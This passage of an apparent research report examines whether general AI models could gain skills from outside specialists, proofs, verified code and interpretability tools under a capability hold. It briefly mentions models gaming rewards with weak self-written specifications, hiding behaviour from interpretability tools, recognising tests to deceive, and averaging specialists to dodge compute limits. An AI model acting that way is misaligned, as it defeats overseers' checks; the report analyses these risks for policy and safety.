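Reflection AI also sees a practical advantage in being able to develop and test each specialist independently before combining them. DeepSeek presents distillation as a way to avoid the performance loss that often follows mixed reinforcement learning or merging weights directly.

Upstage doesn't just fine-tune the student on the specialists' written answers, because it expects the errors that build up after imitation to hurt most in a model that must work in every field. It also leaves out rewards for correct answers. Training on those rewards with GRPO requires several answers to each prompt, while distillation requires only one, so distillation can cover more prompts with the same amount of computing. Leaving out the rewards gives up a chance to surpass the specialists, which Upstage accepts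 because its aim was to match them.

These are developers' explanations of their own choices, not controlled tests. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a partial comparison in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*. They fine-tuned one model on pooled data from five fields, and it scored below the relevant specialist in every field, averaging 65.9 against the specialists' 70.9. But only the specialists had gone through reinforcement learning, so the comparison may overstate how much mixing data lowers performance.

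### How much survives the merge

Reflection AI tested its merged model against both teachers. In the fields that only the reasoning specialist taught, Beam stayed close to it:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Beam scored 81.1% and its teacher 80.6%.
- On the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), Beam scored 96.9% and its teacher 97.3%.
- The largest loss was on DeepSWE, another software test, where Beam scored 40.2% and its teacher 43.4%.
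- The largest gain was on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of software repair, where Beam scored 67.1% and its teacher 62.2%.

Before the on-policy stage, Reflection AI had fine-tuned the student on the data used to train both specialists and on traces the specialists generated. Fine-tuning alone did not recover the performance of both. The company also hid hard reasoning problems inside conversational requests to test whether the student had combined its two sets of skills or only acted like one teacher or the other depending on how the prompt looked. The student reasoned about as well as before, although models sometimes ignored small changes to a request, such as a different output format.

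Chang and colleagues merged five specialists that came from one 30-billion-parameter model for images and text. Their fields included scientific reasoning, reading documents and finding the right place to click on a screen. The researchers computed how each specialist's parameters differed from the base model's. They randomly dropped some of the differences, enlarged the rest to compensate, and added the average to the base model. This merge took no training, and they followed it with 50 updates of on-policy distillation.

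The base model scored 58.1 on average, the averaged model 67.6 and the finished student 69.8. Choosing the best specialist for each field would give 70.9. The student therefore recovered about 91% of the specialists' advantage over the base model, and averaging alone had already recovered about 74%.

Averaging requires the weights of every specialist but almost no computation. If a hold on general capability allowed any model whose latest training covered a single field, a company could legally train all five of these specialists and then average them into a better general model. The averaging would barely count toward a limit on training computation.

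### A merge that lost the mathematics

Li and colleagues got a much worse result from the standard method in September 2026. They used Qwen3.5 models with 9, 4 and 2 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on following instructions. A fourth copy, the student, learned from all three for 80 updates, with each prompt going to the specialist for its field.

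When test answers were limited to about 8,000 tokens, the student kept only 14% to 32% of the mathematics specialist's gain. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, it was no better at mathematics than before the merge. The table gives average scores on two mathematics competitions with the longer limit.

| Model size | Student before training | Mathematics specialist | Standard multi-teacher distillation | Domain-normalised distillation | Imitation of stored answers |
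|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 60.2% | 64.6% | 59.3% | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| 4 billion | 52.2% | 54.2% | 50.2% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| 2 billion | 17.6% | 22.1% | 17.0% | 20.7% | 23.1% |

The cause was an imbalance in the strength of the feedback. The feedback on each token is the log(T/S) score described earlier. In the first batch, these scores were 2.3 to 4.4 times as spread out for the instruction-following specialist as for all fields together, and about half as spread out for the mathematics specialist. Instruction-following answers are short and supplied only about 1% of the tokens. Yet at the start of training they accounted for 94% of the combined gradient in the 4-billion-parameter student. (The gradient determines how training changes the parameters.)

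Li and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each field's feedback by a number w:

w = spread of feedback across all fields / spread of feedback in this field

They kept the multiplier w between 0.25 and 4. Feedback half as spread out as the whole gets a multiplier of 2. Feedback 4.4 times as spread out would get 0.23, which the lower limit raises to 0.25. With this change, called domain normalisation, the student kept roughly 70% to 90% of the mathematics specialist's gain in the table above.

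At the two smaller sizes, they also tried each half of the correction separately. Reducing the instruction-following feedback produced most of the improvement in the average score, and doubling the mathematics feedback helped less. A student that learned only from the mathematics specialist kept at least 85% of the specialist's gain, so the student could learn the skill, but the standard recipe had hindered it. Short training probably also contributed, since another 80 updates raised the standard method's average score across all fields by 1.0 to 1.7 points.

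The most surprising result, in the last column of the table, is that students that imitated stored answers from the specialists did better than students trained by either form of on-policy distillation. With imitation, the 4-billion-parameter student averaged 55.9% across all six tests, compared with 52.5% with domain normalisation, and beat the mathematics and code specialists in their own fields.

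The comparison is uneven because the stored answers could be twice as long as the ones used in on-policy training, and the methods needed different amounts of computation. In the small-model experiments described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that imitation was well behind on instruction following. Which method keeps more of a specialist's skill seems to depend on the details. But if training on stored text can work this well, keeping a specialist's probabilities private may not stop others from copying its skill.

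### A student that overtook its specialists

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, set out to make a student model better than its teachers. They trained four 4-billion-parameter specialist teachers, each on one type of puzzle, such as working out who is lying or combining numbers to reach a target. They trained the 8-billion-parameter student on an equal mix of all four types for 300 updates.

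In their method, a verifier first marks the student's answers, and the marks give an update g, which says how to change the student's scores for possible next tokens. The researchers then compare the specialist with a copy of itself from before its reinforcement learning. The comparison shows which tokens the training made more or less likely and gives a direction d, scaled to have length 1. The method enlarges the part of the student's update that lies along this direction:

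new update = g + λ · (g · d) · d

Here g · d measures how far the update points along d, and λ is normally 0.5. For example, let d be (1, 0). An update of (2, 1) becomes (3, 1). If the verifier's marks instead produce an update of (−2, 1), it becomes (−3, 1), and the student moves away from the specialist faster. The specialist affects the size of the step, but the student never has to match the specialist. Park and colleagues phase in the enlargement of updates that point away from the specialist, because these updates are less reliable early in the student's training.

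The student's average rose from 5.0% before training to 58.8%, compared with 44.7% for the specialists and 43.1% for standard multi-teacher distillation. The student beat the relevant specialist on all four puzzle types, by 7.7 to 23.2 points. The figures for trained students are averages of measurements taken at five points during training.

Much of the student's lead came from its size and the verifier. When Park and colleagues trained the same student on all four puzzles by reinforcement learning, without specialists, it averaged 47.7% and beat the specialists on three of the four. The specialists' guidance added another 11 points. Training on everything at once also outperformed standard distillation here, which counts against the view that separate training is always better.

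Park's student could overtake its teachers because it was larger than they were and a verifier rewarded its correct answers. Li's students were the same size as their teachers and received no such reward. These differences don't explain why standard distillation lost mathematical ability in Li's study but recovered about 96% of the specialists' lead over the untrained student in Park's.

The size of that lead probably matters. Park's specialists were about 40 points ahead of the untrained student, so the student had a lot to learn from them. Li's mathematics specialists were only 2 to 4.5 points ahead, and modest interference from another field could erase that lead. Park's four specialists also learned similar puzzles by the same method, which may have kept their feedback on a similar scale.

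### Specialists from outside the company

These merges had advantages that an outside specialist would lack. Most of the specialists came from the same base model as the student. Park's came from a smaller model in the same family. As Chang and colleagues point out, a shared base gives models the same internal structure, which averaging requires, and the same vocabulary of tokens, which on-policy distillation requires. (A shared base may also let models pass on hidden traits through their data, which a later section covers.)

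The developers in these examples also controlled their specialists. They could run a teacher on any answer the student wrote, and DeepSeek could save its teachers' internal states. Park's method needs the specialist's probabilities from before and after its reinforcement learning. If an outside company owned the specialist, it would have to agree to provide this access.

A Lean prover built from scratch, such as NanoProof, has weights unrelated to those of another company's general model, so the company couldn't average the two models. If the prover also divides text into tokens differently, ordinary on-policy distillation won't work either. But anyone can train on the prover's published proofs, and Lean can check new proofs without the prover.

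A protein model that predicts the positions of atoms doesn't produce word probabilities for a language model to match. It could still grade a language model's answers, as the small biological network did in rbio1, or another model could put the protein model's predictions into words.

The closest precedents for a hold that lets outside specialists advance are DeepSeek-V3.2's training data and the stored answers in Li's experiment. In both cases the student learned from text, which one company can pass to another. Motif Technologies, for example, built its general fine-tuning data mainly from datasets in NVIDIA's Nemotron family. However, the text in both precedents came from specialists closely related to the student and was probably easy for it to learn from. The chess model C1 learned from explanations by an unrelated model, so a shared base isn't necessary, but C1's skill was narrow. A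 general model might likewise learn less from an unrelated prover than DeepSeek's model learned from its own specialists.

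## Proofs and verified code as training data

A general model can learn from the proofs that an outside prover's owner publishes, even without any other access to the prover. Formal proofs are unusual as training data because a computer can check whether each one is correct.

### What the computer checks

A mathematician's written proof skips the steps that other mathematicians can fill in. A formal proof has to spell out everything that the checking software can't work out alone. Here is one in Lean, of the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even:

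```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state that if a and b are each twice some number, then a + b is too. The last three are the proof, which names the two halves k and m and gives k + m as half of the sum. The word "omega" calls a built-in procedure that does the remaining arithmetic. If any step failed, Lean would report an error.

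A verified program comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification for every permitted input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone tried. Dafny is a programming language designed for this kind of checking, and Verus is a tool for checking Rust programs. Programmers can also write and verify programs in Lean.

Most text on the internet has no such check. Finding the mistakes in a million pages of informal mathematics would take many expert readers. With formal proofs, a developer can have a model write a million attempts, run them through Lean and delete the ones it rejects, without anyone reading them.

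### How a prover learns from its own proofs

Developers train theorem-proving models in a loop. The model generates proofs, Lean checks them, and the model trains on those that pass before it generates more. *Pythagoras-Prover* describes one such loop in detail.

The developers began with public collections of mathematics problems written in ordinary language. One model translated each problem into a Lean statement. To catch mistranslations, the developers had each statement translated back and dropped it if the result didn't match the original. For the easy and medium problems, an older open prover then tried twice to prove each remaining statement, and the developers kept the statement if Lean accepted at least one of the proofs.

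They also used the failures, sorting Lean's error messages into seven categories, such as mismatched types and references to theorems that don't exist. General models then wrote simpler versions of the failed problems, each aimed at the step that had gone wrong. This raised the success rate of translation into Lean by 30% in relative terms.

The new prover first learned by imitating proofs, starting with easy ones and moving to hard ones. Each training item could be at most 8,192 tokens long. If a reasoning trace and its proof together exceeded that limit, the developers kept only the proof. If the proof alone exceeded it, they discarded the item.

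The prover was then trained with reinforcement learning. It made eight attempts at each problem and was rewarded when Lean accepted a proof of the right statement. The developers used only problems on which between one and five attempts succeeded, since a prover gets no useful signal from problems it always fails or always solves. This stage helped only a little, which the developers took as a sign that imitating well-ordered, verified proofs had already taught the model most of what it could learn.

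To produce the altered items mentioned earlier, a general model rewrote each statement in five ways, for example by generalising it or turning one step into a separate problem. The newly trained prover wrote one proof for each rewritten statement and then trained on the results. Checking every proof in Lean would have taken too much computing time. When the developers checked a random sample of 2,000 afterwards, 87.8% passed, so about one in eight was wrong. Machine checking saves human labour, but at this scale it takes so much computing that developers sometimes go without it.

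### What a checked proof can get wrong

Lean, like Levine's imaginary tool for inequalities, can accept a correct proof of a statement that its author did not intend. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero in Lean, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a careless translation of a problem about differences can become a theorem about something else. A translation may also introduce assumptions that contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would then accept a proof of any conclusion. Translating statements back into ordinary language catches some of these errors, but the model that does the translating can miss them.

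A correct proof of the right statement may still be poor training data, because rewarding a prover only for correctness does not encourage brevity or clarity. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Seed-Prover, whose Lean proof of the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad ran to 4,357 lines, 16 times as long as the informal version.

Gu and colleagues trained a model to shorten such proofs. The model wrote four shorter versions of each of 145,000 proofs, and Lean checked which were valid. They then trained it on the shortest valid version of each proof if that version was at least a fifth shorter than the original, and repeated this three times. By shortening the same proofs repeatedly, the finished system cut proofs of standard competition problems by an average of 87%, and cut one proof of a university-level problem from 1,097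 tokens to 76.

They then tested whether shorter proofs make better training data. They trained two copies of the same model on the same problems, one with the original proofs, which averaged 147 tokens, and one with shortened proofs, which averaged 85. The model trained on the shortened proofs scored about 2% better. The experiment was preliminary and even the original proofs were fairly short, so it provides little evidence about training a student model on proofs thousands of lines long. Shorter proofs also aren't always more instructive, since some of the shortened ones replaced an efficient argument with a brute-force check of every case.

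Provers can also depend on the exact form of the problems they were trained on. *Pythagoras-Prover* altered a standard set of test problems in the same five ways as its training data, and every prover it tested did worse on the altered version.

### What verified programs add

Verified programs have the same weakness as formal proofs, because a program can satisfy its specification without doing what the specification's author wanted. For example, if the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the items in the input.

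If a model writes both the program and its specification during training, it can earn its reward by writing specifications that are easy to satisfy. A developer can write the specifications by hand, which brings back the human labour, or test each one against examples with known answers. For example, a specification for sorting is too weak if it accepts an empty list as the sorted form of 3, 1, 2.

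A good verified program includes some of the reasoning for why it is correct, which most Python or JavaScript code leaves out. To verify a loop, a programmer usually has to write an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. In a program that finds the largest number in a list, the invariant might be that the current candidate is at least as large as every number examined so far. A student model trained on verified programs could therefore learn how to justify a loop as well as how to write one.

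That may or may not help with ordinary programming, much of which consists of finding out what users want and working with large codebases that have no specification. A fair test would train one copy of a model on verified programs and another on the same amount of ordinary code, then have both repair real software. If the first copy became better at repairing Python, not just at writing Dafny, the skill would have transferred. For a hold, this would matter more than a gain in theorem proving, because better programming directly speeds up AI development.

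### From AlphaProof to Gemini

Google is the best-known example of a company that built mathematical specialists before it had a strong general model. In 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system, together solved four of the six olympiad problems and scored 28 of 42 points. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the computation took two to three days. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, then said that Google would build the strengths of both systems into Gemini, its general model.

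A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini explores several solutions in parallel, solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit of 4.5 hours.

Luong and Lockhart (2025) wrote in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google had trained this version with new reinforcement learning techniques that could use more "theorem-proving data", along with data on problem-solving and multi-step reasoning. They did not say where that data came from or whether Gemini learned from AlphaProof's proofs. They also wrote that Gemini had access to a selected collection of good solutions, but did not make clear whether it trained on them or consulted them while working.

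Hassabis's stated plan and the mention of theorem-proving data make it plausible that AlphaProof contributed, but Luong and Lockhart described the 2025 approach as based purely on natural language and AlphaProof as a separate, ongoing project.

A general model could also reach this level without AlphaProof. Willison noted, in a post also titled *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, that an OpenAI model solved the same five problems with the same score in the same month. Neither company's model used Lean during the test, and OpenAI said it had not optimised its model for the olympiad. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had declined an invitation to a Lean version of the competition because it was working on general reasoning in natural language.

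The transfer from DeepSeekMath-V2 to DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is clearer because DeepSeek says directly that it reused the specialist's dataset and reward method. DeepSeekMath-V2 writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so a trained model, rather than Lean, grades them. Both models reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad problems.

This shows that a company can reuse a specialist's data and grading method together. It is unclear how much each contributed, because DeepSeek also trained Speciale only on reasoning data and reduced the penalty for long answers. Those choices made Speciale narrower than the standard DeepSeek-V3.2, so it is a weaker example of a general model learning a specialist's skill.

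### OpenAI's release of October 2026

In both of those cases, one company owned the specialist and the general model. A large OpenAI release better shows what outsiders receive when a developer publishes proofs but not the model that produced them. On 6 October 2026, the company posted 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an "internal frontier model", so they came from a general model and not a specialist prover, though the files would be much the same for an outside trainer either way.

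OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Each result took on average as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate in *On mass-produced math* at 1 to 20 million tokens.

They also found that 42% of the 372 problems, or about 156, came with a complete Lean proof. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) puts the share at 22%, or 162 of the 722 manuscripts. The counts roughly agree, but the percentages differ because one article divides by problems and the other by papers.

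OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the release because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would reject a proof containing such an error. But four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This is easier to confirm for some statements than for others. One theorem in the release says that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library, so a mismatch is unlikely.

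A developer elsewhere could use the material in several ways:

- The papers contain new theorems and methods, which a general model could learn as it learns from any other mathematical text.
- The Lean proofs are verified examples to imitate. Many would be too long for a recipe like that of *Pythagoras-Prover*, but a developer could cut them into smaller theorems. Gu and colleagues got 518,000 small theorems by splitting up outlines of longer proofs.
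- The Lean statements can serve as exercises with Lean as the verifier, and the student can find proofs of its own.
- Another model could write explanations of how someone might have found each proof, as Gemini did with Stockfish's moves.

The licence does not prevent use of the material as training data. Actu Alt Plus reports that OpenAI used Apache 2.0, which allows anyone to copy and adapt the material, including for profit.

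The developer wouldn't get most of the work behind the proofs. OpenAI supplied prompts and compressed summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of them. A student therefore can't learn from the approaches the model tried and abandoned, from how it chose among them, or from the attempts at the roughly 3,600 problems that produced no published result. Chen and colleagues' students learned well from specialists' training logs, and half of their training set consisted of failed attempts. The collection is also small, with 722 papers compared with the 800,000 verified items used to train *Pythagoras-Prover*, although each paper may contain far more mathematics.

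Some mathematicians want companies to disclose more. Constantin reports that in September an advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. It also asked them to stop testing hard problems on private models, to keep them from getting ahead of everyone else. Under a hold, fuller disclosure by a specialist model's owner would also make the proofs better training data.

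### Why specialist proofs matter less now, and when they could matter more

In 2024 the leading mathematical systems were specialists, but general models have since overtaken them. By February 2026, AI models had solved more than half of the ten research-level questions in a challenge called First Proof, with varying amounts of human help. Mathematicians had picked questions unlikely to be in the models' training data, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

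Later that year, an OpenAI model made progress on a geometry problem that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. Breaking Math's *OpenAI Just Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem. Should Mathematicians Be Worried?* stresses that this was a general-purpose reasoning model, not a system built for geometry. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new general model, GPT-6 Astra, produced results in September on several problems that had been open for decades. The October release followed.

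This was partly deliberate. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that OpenAI's olympiad team favoured methods that could improve reasoning in many fields over tools made for mathematics.

A leading general model can now learn little from a weaker prover's proofs, except perhaps how to write better Lean. General models often help train provers instead. For example, they wrote many of the practice problems for *Pythagoras-Prover*, whose larger version still solved only 93 of 672 problems on a test drawn from a university mathematics competition. But companies with weaker general models could gain from specialist proofs, especially since these are often free to download.

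A hold would change this over time, because general models would stop improving while provers could keep training on new proofs for as long as someone supplied suitable problems and paid for the checking. Provers may not need much computing power, since the smaller *Pythagoras-Prover* beat a far larger prover. But a prover like that starts far behind today's best general models and could take a long time to catch up. To keep improving, it would also need harder problems, which general models frozen at one level might struggle to provide.

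Specialists would surpass general models much sooner if the hold let a company train a copy of its best general model further on proofs alone. The copy would start level with the general model, so any improvement in theorem proving would make it the better prover. Its proofs would then be worth learning from, and the general model would be well prepared to do so because it would already know a great deal of mathematics and could translate the formal steps into the kind of written explanation that improved C1's chess.

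## Interpretability explanations as training data

An interpretability tool's output is about a neural network, often one particular network, so it is less obvious what another model could gain from it than from a theorem prover's output about mathematics. It is also harder to check, because there is no equivalent of Lean to confirm that an explanation of a model is right.

### What the tools produce

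When a language model reads text, each of its layers computes many activations for every token. Some tools find and label features, which are patterns in these activations that recur with a certain kind of input. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for which a good label would be "city names". To choose a label automatically, the tool has a second model use each candidate label to guess where in a text the feature would be active. It keeps the label that produces the guesses closest to the real activations.

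Other work describes circuits, which are parts of a network that carry out a task together. A well-known circuit, the induction head, continues patterns from earlier in the same text. Given "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", it finds the earlier "a" and predicts "2". Researchers test ideas about circuits by swapping activations. They might run a model on "Paris is the capital of", replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and see whether the answer changes to Italy.

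The newest tools translate activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a tool at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, reads the activations h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training makes the average error as small as possible:

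loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction is worse, so the verbaliser learns to include it. The finished tools recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. However, the formula does not require the text to be true, and the descriptions often invent details. For a passage about a dynasty, the tool may name a king the passage never mentions.

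In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The tool's description of the activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and turned the edited text back into activations. When they pushed the model's own activations in that direction, its rhyme changed about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

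### How explanations could raise ability

A developer could train a general model to write explanations like those an interpretability tool produces, using the tool's explanations as training data. This is distillation in the strict sense, with the tool as teacher. The developer could also use the tool to score a model during training and reward the model when certain features are active or inactive. The tool then acts as a verifier, which counts as distillation only in the wider sense.

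People, or AI systems that do research, could also read the explanations and design better architectures or training methods. The knowledge passes through the designers, so this isn't distillation. None of the tool's output has to enter a training set, so filtering the training data wouldn't prevent it.

### Models trained to explain activations

Li and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to label features of the original model, which stayed fixed. They inserted each feature into the copy as if it were a word and trained the copy to write the feature's label, using the same cross-entropy loss as ordinary imitation. On features absent from its training, the copy's labels scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the reference labels, as judged by another language model. Reusing the label of the most similar training feature scored 59, and an untrained copy scored 40.

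They also trained models to predict the results of two kinds of experiment on Qwen3-8B. In one, the researchers swapped activations. In the other, they removed a hint such as "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question, and the explainer had to predict whether Qwen's answer would change and to what. The table shows how often the whole prediction was right.

| Experiment on Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
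|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

A model generally learned to explain its own activations better than a different model learned to explain them. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B explained that model's activations better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did. Llama-3-8B, a close relative, did about as well as the copy.

A label such as "city names" is useful as training data only together with the activations it describes, and those activations are specific to one model. A company that downloaded published labels for someone else's model would learn how to explain that model, but would probably learn less about its own unless the two were closely related.

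In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained three open models and Claude Haiku 3.5 to answer any question about activations. They used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a chatbot's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in using a passage's activations to guess the words just before or after it. Training the smallest model took 10 hours on one high-end processor.

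The oracles were then tested on models with hidden knowledge. In one test, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, fine-tuning had taught models facts about invented people, such as their favourite food. Given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, the oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, up from about 5% without oracle training. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrongly without expressing doubt.

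An oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text, as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this problem and proposes using better conversational data and activations from several layers at once. According to the paper, though, the largest gains would probably come from a better training task that needs no human labels.

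The main experiments on oracles and self-explanation measured how well models explain activations, so they don't show whether the same training makes a model better at mathematics, programming or anything else. Karvonen and colleagues found that more varied training usually improved results on unfamiliar tasks, but all of those tasks involved reading activations. A general model would gain one more strong field, with no evidence yet that the gain transfers to other fields.

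A developer may not need a specialist for this. Most of the oracles' training answers came from the original text, which the researchers already had, rather than from another interpretability tool. A hold that kept such tools' outputs away from general models would therefore not stop a developer from training its own oracle.

The new field could still matter for safety. Li and colleagues caution that a system that better understands how it works might be better at deception, for example by recognising when it is being tested and behaving differently.

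### Explanations as a training signal

Suppose a tool finds a feature that is active when a model is guessing. A developer could subtract a penalty from the usual reward for a correct answer:

reward = correctness − c · activity of the guessing feature

With c at 0.5, a correct answer would earn 1.0 if the feature were inactive and 0.7 if its activity were 0.6. The model would learn to avoid whatever activates the feature. If that led it to work through problems more carefully, it would improve in every field where it used to guess.

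In Hobbhahn and Chan's 2023 collection of opinions, *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, Google DeepMind interpretability researcher Neel Nanda said he thought that adding interpretability to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, could easily improve both ability and alignment. Training against an interpretability tool can also make the tool less informative, because a model may keep the unwanted behaviour but represent it in a way the tool misses.

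Li and colleagues similarly suggest generating an explanation of how a model ought to behave, then training the model to match it. Neither proposal came with an experiment, so the evidence for this approach is much weaker than for training on explanations as text. The edited rhyme shows that changing an explanation can alter what a model writes, but the researchers made that change while the model was running and did not train it.

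### Knowledge that passes through designers

The standard historical example is H3, an architecture that Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) presented in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare every token with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. State space models instead carry a running summary forward, which takes less computation on long texts, but they were worse at predicting language.

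To find out why, Fu and colleagues used two artificial tasks based on work by Anthropic researchers, who had argued that induction heads account for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. One task was to recall the token that followed a special marker, and the other was to recall the value paired with a given key. Existing state space models did badly on both. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could not remember a token after a particular event or compare tokens across a sequence, and built a layer that could do both.

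| Architecture | Marker task | Key task | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention (Transformer) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The researchers used tiny two-layer models for the artificial tasks and models with about 125 million parameters for the web text.

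The researchers also measured a rise in general ability when they combined H3 with attention. A hybrid that used H3 in most layers and attention in two reached a perplexity of 19.6, better than the Transformer's. Larger hybrids, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, beat Transformers of the same size on most tasks in SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

The interpretability finding explains only part of the H3 hybrid's performance. Gated State Spaces had failed the recall tasks, but a hybrid of Gated State Spaces and attention still reached a perplexity of 19.8, so adding two attention layers seems to have mattered much more than the choice of the other layers. The finding's contribution is clearer in models without attention, where H3 closed most of the gap between state space models and Transformers.

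*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that H3 is not an isolated case. According to the essay, many fundamental improvements to models came from long study of attention, including its tendency to concentrate on certain tokens for no obvious reason. Much of that study was informal and intuitive, so counting only papers from interpretability teams would understate its effect.

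Explanations can also expose faults in training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained text from the model's activations, which indicated that the model was representing the user as a non-native speaker of English. This led them to training data with prompts translated into English and answers left in the original language. Repairing such data makes a model more reliable, and the same method could find data errors that make it worse at mathematics or programming.

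The designer could also be an AI agent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents found the root cause of its bad behaviour more often than agents with other tools did. Agents might also be able to find the causes of weak performance this way.

### The dispute over publishing

H3 helped start an argument over whether researchers should publish interpretability work at all. Hobbhahn and Chan proposed deciding case by case, weighing a result's benefit to alignment against its benefit to capability. They recommended showing riskier work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They acknowledged that interpretability had produced very few capability gains, but thought this might only mean the field was too far behind to be useful. Better tools would probably help both safety and capability more.

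The researchers consulted disagreed about publishing interpretability work. Richard thought it was plainly good to publish almost everything. Nanda worried that secrecy would paralyse a young field, and thought the choice of research topic mattered more than the decision to publish. Stephen Casper pointed out that methods for making models more interpretable usually make them less capable, and that work too dangerous to publish is often better left undone. Nate Soares wanted a large community whose members shared results freely with each other but with no one else.

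Another contributor, Lucius, gave the clearest reason for expecting danger later. He thought alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that performed about as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Anyone who understood models that well could probably also build far better ones than today's, since engineers had found current designs largely by guesswork.

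Commenters on the same post added that tools improve when many people use and repair them, which secrecy prevents. Others replied that far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so a discovery useful for both will mostly advance capabilities.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, an online post about H3, concluded that most good interpretability research should stay unpublished. Its author doubted that H3 would become a leading architecture but took it as proof that better understanding can lead to more capable models. In the replies, one researcher objected that no capability advance credited to interpretability had reached state-of-the-art models, though this was an early judgment, since H3 dated from December 2022. Another commenter proposed studying models' values as a compromise, because those findings are more likely to help alignment than capability. The objection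 was that narrow studies can miss problems nobody has thought to look for.

Since then, two leading teams have moved away from the work that Lucius described. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on practical problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. It has proved difficult to explain a model's mechanisms fully, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Such translation is also becoming more necessary as models write out less of their reasoning.

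A translation can reveal that a model has a rhyme in mind, but not how the model found it, which a designer would need to know to build the skill into another system. This somewhat weakens the case for secrecy. Anthropic has published the training code for its translation tool, along with trained versions for popular open models. The remaining risk is that other developers will use such tools to find and fix faults in their own training.

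Full explanation may still be possible. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) is that researchers can already understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He reports that an old image model had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but that at least 99% became easy to interpret with later improvements to the architecture. Engineers had made those improvements to help deep networks learn, so in this case the same changes improved both capability and interpretability, contrary to the trade-off Casper described. If Cammarata is right, researchers may soon have the detailed knowledge of mechanisms that Hobbhahn and Chan wanted to share cautiously.

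## Does training on one field raise ability in others?

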